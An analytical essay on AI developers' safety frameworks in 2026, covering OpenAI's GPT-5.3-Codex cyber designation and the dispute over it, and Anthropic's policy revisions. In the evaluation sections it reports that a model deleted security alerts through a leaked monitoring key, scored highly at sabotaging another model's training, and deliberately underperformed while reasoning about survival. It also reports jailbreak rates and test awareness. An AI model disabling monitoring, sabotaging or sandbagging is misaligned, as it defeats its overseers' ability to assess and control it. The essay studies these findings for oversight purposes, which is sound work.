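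The choice of prompts is just as important. xAI instructs Grok 4 Fast to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm, because malice is often hard to distinguish from curiosity. A test full of openly malicious requests would therefore measure the easiest cases. The uncertainty is now about how well the test resembles a real attack rather than about the model's abilities, and a narrow margin of error does not reduce it.

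Behavioural limits are also a poor measure of the risk from stolen weights. A thief can delete a system prompt, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed how easily a skilled team can train a model to stop refusing. To decide how carefully to guard the weights, a developer still needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards. METR found no commitment in xAI's framework to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, and no conditions for halting development.

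xAI does measure capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which follows a newer framework, reports on harmful behaviour first and then separately on abilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation. Such results could support a precautionary designation, but only if a particular level of ability triggered stronger safeguards. A limit on behaviour alone does not provide that trigger.

### What the public learns from an unclear result

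Google's system gives the public more information about uncertainty than OpenAI's "treated as High" label. The Deep Think card showed that the model had reached the alert threshold, that Google had not determined whether it had reached the CCL, and that more tests were planned. When Google reports an alert without a designation, readers can also tell which side of the CCL the company thinks the model is on.

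Readers can't check much of that reasoning. The Gemini 3 Pro report does not give the score that triggers a cyber alert, and Google does not name its outside testers, which Zvi criticised. He later complained that the Argon report included results but gave him "no way to tell what they meant". Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model to reach the cyber alert, was already in use when Fortune (2025) reported that its model card was missing.

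A behavioural score is easier to compare and repeat, but it can completely hide doubt about what a model can do. If xAI did not know whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, the model's low rate of harmful answers would look the same as a harmless model's. The public would learn that the safeguards had worked on the test prompts, but not how much safety depended on them.

By 2026, Google DeepMind and xAI were both publishing evidence about their models' capabilities and about their safeguards or behaviour. The Argon report includes capability assessments and tests of how well safeguards against cyber, chemical and biological misuse withstand attacks. The Grok 4.20 card covers abilities and behaviour.

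## GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over what the High level required

By autumn 2025, OpenAI routinely treated its new reasoning models as High in biology, but it still decided case by case in cybersecurity. It judged two coding models to be below High in November and December, then treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level. Within a week, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that the High level requires.

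### Three cards in eleven weeks

OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced ways to exploit a flaw, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or stay hidden. It matched a test to each skill.

- **Capture the flag:** The model has to break into a program or server to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used professional-level puzzles and gave the model many attempts at each.
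- **Cyber Range:** The model attacks a simulated network and has to chain several steps together. It passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries.
- **CVE-Bench:** The model probes web applications for real flaws without seeing the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly easy to find, so the test is mainly about whether the model finds them every time.

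OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the November model fell short on capture the flag and CVE-Bench. The model had improved a lot, largely because of compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its memory for one session. The security company Irregular found it no better at hacking than GPT-5, but had little time to experiment with compaction. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended against a High classification. It also told OpenAI's leadership to make the tests harder, speed up work on cyber safeguards, and make sure outside testers were drawing out the model's full ability.

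A month later, GPT-5.2-Codex set a new best score on capture the flag but again missed the threshold on CVE-Bench. OpenAI argued in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) that a pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with attacks at scale. GPT-5.3-Codex then passed all three tests.

The table uses the February set of Cyber Range scenarios, which added four to the 11 from December.

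| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of card | November 18, 2025 | December 18, 2025 | February 5, 2026 |
| Capture the flag | Below threshold | Best score so far | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex; passed |
| CVE-Bench | Below threshold | 87%; below threshold | 90%; passed |
| Cyber Range, 11 older scenarios | 9 solved | 8 solved | 10 solved |
| Cyber Range, 4 new scenarios | 0 solved | 0 solved | 2 solved |
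| OpenAI's conclusion | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |

The CVE-Bench result is weak evidence of a difference between the last two models. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three attempts. If the attempts are independent, the difference is 3 points, plus or minus about 9. If OpenAI kept the same threshold for both models, chance results in three attempts could have decided whether GPT-5.3-Codex passed.

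The Cyber Range gives better evidence of a real improvement, although the headline percentages are confusing. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's pass rate fell from 81.8% in December to 60% in February, even though it passed the same nine scenarios, because OpenAI had added harder ones. In one of the new scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, worked out how it functioned and used a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

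GPT-5.3-Codex also found a weakness in the test. In a scenario about evading detection, it set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the security monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model kept trying similar tricks without success. The model was playing an attacker, so this isn't evidence that it would do the same in ordinary use. But it does show some skill at disabling monitoring, and the risk at issue in the later dispute depends on that skill.

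Other results were evidence against a High level of capability. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario on evading detection once OpenAI had closed the leak, and it solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage operations. On Irregular's shorter challenges, its only clear lead over GPT-5.2-Codex was in simulated network attacks (86% against 68%). GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had never treated as High in cyber, scored 100% on those attacks with different software tools. The Cyber Range's pass rule is also lenient, because a model gets 16 tries at each scenario and would pass more than half the time with only a 5% chance of success on each try.

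Passing such a generous test cannot establish that the danger exists, so OpenAI was right to claim only that it could not rule out the High level. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), because he presented a precautionary designation as a finding.

### The safeguards OpenAI did add

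OpenAI put most of its effort into stopping misuse by customers. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful actions, such as stealing credentials, and built a two-stage monitor like the one it used for biology. Users who often make risky requests must verify their identity, and OpenAI can ban them or send their traffic to a weaker model.

The monitor was far from reliable. On a deliberately hard set of examples, its second stage caught 77.8% of dangerous prompts and 88.8% of dangerous answers, and only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were dangerous. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request.

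OpenAI did not consider the six jailbreaks a reason to delay the launch, because it expected to detect and ban people who used them. SAG agreed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Whether or not this judgment was too generous, OpenAI had followed its procedure for misuse by writing a Safeguards Report, having SAG review it, and summarising it for the public in the system card.

The card describes no such report on misalignment, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but it conceded that this monitoring, which happened after the fact, did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

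### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, seized on this gap. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the complaint on February 10, five days after the launch. The group's argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity.
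2. OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have those safeguards in place when it deployed the model.
4. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI accepted the second step and disputed the first. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI promised to clarify this in a later version. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", according to proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including SAG. The spokesperson said OpenAI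 was confident it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, and that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's later account, Gallagher writes that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also found the language clear, and that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

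California's attorney general could settle the dispute after the release. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over the release appears to have followed.

### What the framework's text supports

Both passages are in the same row of the table in OpenAI's framework. The safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The risks column describes how a model might get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. That description begins with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

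OpenAI's reading has some support. The table calls the safeguards "risk-specific", which suggests that each one addresses a risk in the column beside it. Under the framework, staff also match each safeguard to a plausible way of causing severe harm. If a model cannot act alone for long enough to escape control, a misalignment safeguard may have nothing to prevent.

But the safeguards column has its own conditions: safeguards against misuse apply to external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a further condition, this column was the obvious place to put it. The card also does not argue that internal use was too small to count, and it describes a "large-scale monitoring system" covering all internal use of Codex with standard tools.

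An appendix to the framework is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims a developer could make to show that misalignment risk is under control. The first is that the model lacks autonomous capability, and the suggested evidence is a set of tests for long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, a model without that autonomy would never need misalignment safeguards, so this claim would have almost no use. The claim makes much more sense if the requirement applies to every model rated High in cybersecurity and a lack of autonomy is one way to meet it.

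The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy does not resolve the dispute. It calls for a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked field. Taken literally, that would cover every model OpenAI has treated as High in biology since ChatGPT agent. But the entry is in a list of responses to particular abilities, so it may apply only to models that already have long-range autonomy.

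On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. That reading would not necessarily have required new controls before OpenAI's staff could use GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could instead have written a Safeguards Report arguing that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, set out the evidence and the remaining risk, and had SAG review it. OpenAI says that SAG did confirm the judgement on autonomy, but there seems to be no report, and so no written case that someone could later check.

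Such a report would have had to overcome a problem with the evidence.

### Two burdens of proof in one card

OpenAI put the burden on showing that the model was safe in cybersecurity, but reversed that burden for autonomy. It wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had the necessary long-range autonomy, and treated this lack of evidence as enough. In the same passage, it admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this capability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench.

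Cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy overlap so much that it is hard to justify different standards for them. OpenAI's framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long enough sequence of actions to realise a High-level threat, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. One of the two ways to reach High in cybersecurity is to automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. A model that can do that has most of what the definition of autonomy requires. OpenAI said it could not rule out this kind of automation for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is hard to see how the company could be confident about autonomy.

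The overlap is partial. A model can also reach High by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities, which takes less independence, and the definition of autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it. OpenAI could have argued that its doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex did not extend to these abilities, but it did not make that argument in the card.

Some direct evidence supported OpenAI's position. METR had estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR thought that even a model able to handle 20-hour tasks would probably be unable to automate AI research or survive on its own outside human control. GPT-5.3-Codex was a later model, but it would have needed a very large jump to reach either capability. Its failure on every CyScenarioBench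 challenge also suggests that it could not stay on track during long operations.

However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks without help.

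Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex had low rates of covert misbehaviour but was good at sabotage. When told to sabotage another model's training in a simple simulated setting, it scored 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and outperformed human practitioners. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects like biology, in some cases while reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment.

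OpenAI's monitoring suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to escape or sabotage the company's research, and that is probably correct. But if OpenAI had to be able to rule out the danger, which was the standard for cyber misuse, the published evidence is insufficient.

### The GPT-5.4 card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated four weeks later on March 5, treats a general-purpose model as High in cybersecurity for the first time and repeats the February reasoning almost word for word. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 11 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, and did slightly worse on CVE-Bench.

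The misalignment section is also largely the same, with three changes. OpenAI left out the note about ambiguous wording, so a reader who started with the March card would not learn that anyone had questioned the rule, although the card still links to version 2 of the framework. OpenAI also left out the admission that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, and it refers readers to the February card for its work in this area.

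The third change is an improvement because OpenAI now gives a reason beyond proxy tests for thinking that the model lacks long-range autonomy. While monitoring how staff used models with similar abilities, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, it had seen "limited coherence and goal sustenance", meaning that the models tended to lose track of what they were doing. Observing real work over weeks should reveal more about autonomy than a benchmark can.

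This evidence has two weaknesses. OpenAI could collect it only by first using GPT-5.3-Codex internally, and the complaint was that it had done so without the required safeguards. The evidence also comes from an older model, and GPT-5.4 Thinking seems to be better at this kind of task, solving 5 of 11 CyScenarioBench challenges where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Irregular interpreted the result as a greater ability to plan, keep track of a situation and recover from errors over a long operation. GPT-5.4 Thinking was still unreliable, with an average success rate of only 11%, but its improvement means that "limited coherence" in GPT-5.3-Codex is weaker evidence about the newer model.

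Apollo's findings for GPT-5.4 Thinking were somewhat more reassuring. The model was worse at sabotage than GPT-5.3-Codex, and in Apollo's scenarios it never tried to disable oversight or copy itself elsewhere. However, it showed signs of recognising a test in 21.3% of cases, a higher rate than earlier models, which makes these results harder to trust.

### Which duties come with a precaution

On OpenAI's reading, even a model proven to be High in cybersecurity would be exempt from the misalignment safeguards if it lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI never argued that a precautionary designation brings fewer duties than a confirmed one, so the dispute does not settle whether a developer that treats a model as High must meet all of the level's requirements or may choose the safeguards it thinks useful.

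Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to give a model whose status was in doubt the full set of safeguards, for both deployment and security. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule. At the High level, it requires safeguards before deployment only for systems that "reach" or "cross" the threshold. If a system "appears likely to cross" it, OpenAI commits only to starting work on safeguards, not to finishing them before launch. A lawyer could therefore argue that a precautionary designation creates no duty to have any safeguard ready by launch, and that the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex were voluntary.

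OpenAI would struggle to make that argument. In the card, it says it is "activating the associated safeguards" and calls the safeguards for High cyber capability "a necessary precaution". Neither statement is limited to misuse. A customer or an official would reasonably conclude that OpenAI was applying all the safeguards except any it declared exempt. OpenAI did declare one exception, in a note near the end of a long document.

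There is a reasonable case for letting developers choose which safeguards to adopt, because different safeguards address different dangers, and some dangers require more than one thing to be true. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is High in cyber, and a 60% chance that, if so, it can also act alone for long periods. The chance of both is 30%. By the calculation in the first section, misalignment safeguards would be worthwhile if a missed danger were more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance of autonomy were only 10%, the combined chance would be 5%, and a missed danger would have to be more than 19 times as bad. The developer might then sensibly adopt the misuse safeguards and skip the misalignment ones.

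An all-or-nothing rule could also discourage precaution, because a company that must accept every duty as soon as it admits doubt has a reason not to admit it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

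A company that can choose its safeguards freely will be tempted to skip the ones it finds most inconvenient. Filters on customers' requests cost money and annoy some users. Strict controls on internal use could slow down the company's researchers, who depend on its newest model to build the next one. If the company can also decide that a missing safeguard was never required, outsiders can't tell whether it judged the risk soundly or took a shortcut.

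A better rule would apply every duty by default and let the developer drop one only after showing, to the same standard of proof that led to the designation, that the danger behind it is absent. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that would have meant ruling out long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no test to do. OpenAI would then have had to rely on another claim in its appendix, for example by having a monitor block harmful actions before the model could complete them.

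## Anthropic's 2026 change from thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same week that OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. The company decided that it had not, but called its case for that conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model". Within three weeks, Anthropic had replaced the policy that required the decision.

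### Tests that Opus 4.6 had outgrown

Anthropic had designed its tests for AI R&D-4 to show that a model had not reached the threshold. Each test was a task that a model capable of replacing a researcher would have to complete, so the tests were informative only when models failed them, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them.

| Task | Anthropic's line | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times with standard tools, 427 with experimental ones |
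| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two versions |
| Build tools that help a weaker model play a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Forecast a time series, medium version | Error of 5.8 or less | 5.76 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86, missed |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% | 65.83%, missed |
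| Complete scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.6124 |
| Fix 45 hard software bugs | 22.5 on average | 21.24, missed |

The bug-fixing test belongs to an easier milestone, and Opus 4.6 missed it by about one problem. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604 on the research projects. Anthropic concluded that most of these tests no longer helped rule out AI R&D-4 and planned to drop them.

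The code result was also worrying because better tools might bring Opus 4.6 closer to the threshold after release, without any change to the model. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that speedup only with experimental software around it, which more than doubled its result with the standard setup.

Zvi objected to Anthropic's inference, arguing that if a model does very well on every test for a property, "either you should presume property [X] or you needed better tests". Anthropic was right that passing short tasks doesn't prove that a model can do a job. But the 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was well below the threshold, so losing its main evidence for that should have counted against clearing the model.

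Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested the model and to analyse the results. A model with hidden goals could use such access to distort its assessment. Anthropic found no sign of such goals and didn't think the risk was significant here, but it expected the problem to grow.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Without the automated tests, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of work on tools and software would probably turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

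Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes. Some of their answers had seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. According to the card, each of them either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

Asking people to explain contradictory answers is reasonable, but the card describes no similar conversation with the eleven who said no, some of whom might also have misread the question or changed their minds. Employees also have some reason to soften an answer that could complicate a launch when their company asks them about it. The original answers were not clearly reassuring. If the 16 were a random sample, five yes answers would be compatible with anywhere from 11% to 59% of technical staff agreeing.

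Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of Claude. This one deliberately included staff in infrastructure and maintenance because Anthropic worried that heavy users' work is unusually easy to automate, though it conceded that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it.

Anthropic had better evidence than the survey. Its records of internal use showed that Opus 4.6 failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Staff also reported that the model struggled to revise its plans and to manage a week of ambiguous work. AI R&D-4 requires full automation, so a model that persistently fails in these ways does not reach it. Anthropic was probably right that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, but it published no count of the failures, so outsiders had to rely mostly on the survey.

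METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of the risk report that Anthropic published the same month. In the report, Anthropic argued that because Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers, the risk of its models automating any kind of research was very low. METR pointed out that both the finding about Opus 4.6 and the risk rating therefore depended mainly on the survey's 16 answers.

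Anthropic in effect met the requirements of a precautionary designation for Opus 4.6, a few days late, while maintaining that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. The model already had the ASL-3 security that the threshold would have required. The threshold would also have required a written case about misaligned goals, and Anthropic published one, a report on the risk of sabotage, on February 10, after the launch. Anthropic compared this to its approach with Claude Opus 4.

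In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for reaching that decision had "broken down". He added that every other developer's system was worse. In the second part of his review, he predicted that the process would not reliably get the right answer on Opus 5.

### The same problem in biology

Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed CBRN-4, its 2025 threshold for substantially helping a state weapons programme, but the rule-out was "less clear" than Anthropic would have liked. Opus 4.6 was the first model to pass the rule-out line on all six computational biology tasks. It scored 0.603 on questions about creative biological engineering, while biologists with PhDs had scored 0.14 on a subset of them.

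In one trial, twenty molecular biologists spent up to 20 hours writing plans for novel work. Those with access to Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but experts did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

In another trial, PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic counted critical failures out of a possible 18:

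| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The ranking exactly matches the order of time allowed, so the trial may have measured extra days as much as better models. After consulting experts, Anthropic also lowered its threshold for an important warning from fewer than 4.5 failures to fewer than 1.8, which it thought closer to what a real laboratory would demand. Opus 4.6's result of 6.6 was on the safe side of both thresholds, but the change made its margin look more comfortable, at 4.8 instead of 2.1.

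### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It kept capability thresholds but separated what Anthropic promises to do from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The table below follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version. In its system cards, Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

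| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| CB-2: novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend ASL-3-type protections to more uses; share likely threats with policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
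| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automated research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, malicious employees and the models themselves |

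Version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4, the threshold that had caused significant problems in February. Its main requirement, a written case about misaligned goals, became part of the regular reports. The only remaining threshold for automated research, compressing two years of progress into one, was close to the old AI R&D-5.

The change relies heavily on two new documents. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment and safeguards. For example, Anthropic wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bounty programmes. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to avoid weakening a goal merely because it is falling short. By April it had reported meeting two goals, including one to launch ambitious research projects.

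Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models, plus internal ones that pose significantly more risk. For each threat, Anthropic must present its evidence and safeguards, estimate the risk that remains, and state whether it thinks a threshold has been crossed. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risk. A significantly more capable model that arrives between reports gets its own analysis, usually in its system card.

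The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the result. If Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the result too.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't assess its conclusions. The policy therefore didn't require METR's February review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism. But they normally receive the report after the chief executive has approved it and have 30 days to comment, so their findings can arrive too late to affect the decision. Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers.

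### When Anthropic would still pause

The 2025 policy described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable, as Anthropic put it then. Version 3.0 ended that general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, and both concern models over the automated-research threshold:

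- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own. It will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, where a pause would have the greatest downside. No finding about biological weapons now commits Anthropic to a delay, either.

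In 2025, Anthropic had to act as though its own model was dangerous if it was unsure, but under the new appendix it has no duty to wait if it is unsure about its competitors. A company rarely knows what its rivals have in training, so the conditions for that duty will be hard to meet. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated that it remains free to pause in other cases, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

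Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing the controls for future models in advance was too rigid.

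A personal defence on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. Anthropic had warned in the old text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this view, people who thought the company could not change its commitments had misunderstood.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had broken those promises, which many people had relied on when making important decisions. This is a fair complaint even if anyone could have read the revision clause. A promise that its maker can revise still has value if others expect the maker to face consequences for revising it, and Anthropic gave up that value before any rival had forced it to.

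GovAI narrowly sided with Anthropic, reasoning that honesty about constraints is better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice". It thinks that whether the change does good will depend on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. Other companies' reactions matter because developers had followed Anthropic's lead before, and laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on the resulting frameworks.

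I find the collective-action argument convincing for an unlimited promise to stop and much weaker for the smaller duties.

 
A company can act on doubt about its own model, for instance by adding filters, without giving up its place in the race.

### Two thresholds change their wording

Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

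Under the new text, the model must be able to replace scarce human expertise, not just help. A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes must be able to use the model for every step from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. The new version is stricter in one respect, because harm comparable to COVID-19 now suffices.

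Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". That makes some sense, since almost any good research assistant significantly helps a team of biologists. But the timing is suspicious, because the next major model was two weeks away.

Anthropic also reworked the automated-research threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

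Doubling the speed is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms together normally multiply the effective scale of AI by 9 in a year, so doubling the speed would mean multiplying it by 81. Growth of 27-fold in a year would be 1.5 times the normal speed, well short of the standard. Anthropic also would not count a case in which AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

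### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic published a joint system card for Claude Mythos 5 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

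That sentence comes close to the threshold Anthropic had abandoned two weeks earlier. Under version 3.0, the main question left would have been whether the weapons could be far worse than COVID-19, but under version 3.3 it was whether the model's help could replace a world-leading specialist. The new wording may have changed the result, but not if the uplift concerned only less destructive weapons.

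According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an unofficial summary of the card, teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 did better than teams of specialists in a tabletop study. If that is accurate, the model made up for missing expertise, at least in planning, which bears directly on the new question. The study would still not settle CB-2, because ordinary specialists are not world leaders and the exercise left out laboratory work. But the model's margin below CB-2 looks thin, and Anthropic did not quantify it.

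The 2025 rule would probably have required Anthropic to treat Mythos 5 as over the threshold, since such an unclear judgement hardly shows that the model is far below it. Version 3.4 has no such rule, but Anthropic strengthened its protections anyway. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described models of this class as posing "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors" and admitted that its filters would block some harmless requests. The security company SOCRadar reports that the filters now cover more of biology than a narrow set of weapons questions, partly because of concern about well-resourced actors. When a filter triggers, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

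Anthropic's own plan for CB-2 mostly calls for wider filters. If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, it would have had to do little more than share its analysis with policymakers. The harder measures, such as security against well-resourced thieves, are only recommendations for the industry. The main effect of declaring CB-2 crossed would have been to inform the public of how dangerous the model was.

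Anthropic had a larger margin on automated research. It judged the model to be much less capable than its human engineers and improving at the expected rate. METR's external testing, which is stronger evidence than a staff survey, was consistent with this judgment.

### Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and the word "low"

Anthropic had meanwhile found another kind of evidence for its research determinations. Its May system card for Opus 4.8 gives examples of the model falling short of human researchers, including fabrication and ignored corrections. These examples show what the model lacks more clearly than a score does, but they depend on how well the person used it.

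Zvi raised this objection to the card for Opus 5, which followed in the summer. In one failure, the model sat idle for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study. Zvi argued in *Claude Opus 5* that no smart user would let that happen and that "what matters is what a smart user can elicit". He is right about acceleration, since a supervised model can still speed up research. The failure is better evidence against full replacement, which would require the model to work without a supervisor.

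Anthropic found that Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for the company's scientists and engineers. It also found no dramatic acceleration. As in June, it found CB-1 weapons capabilities but not CB-2. It rated misalignment risk as very low, partly because the model showed no new concerning traits and was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

The September card for Opus 5.5 repeats the two weapons findings and reports no sustained doubling of research speed. The speed finding doesn't show how close research came to doubling, because it would be the same at 1.1 times the normal speed as at 1.9 times. A doubling also has to last for some time before anyone can call it sustained, and by then the models responsible may have been in use for months.

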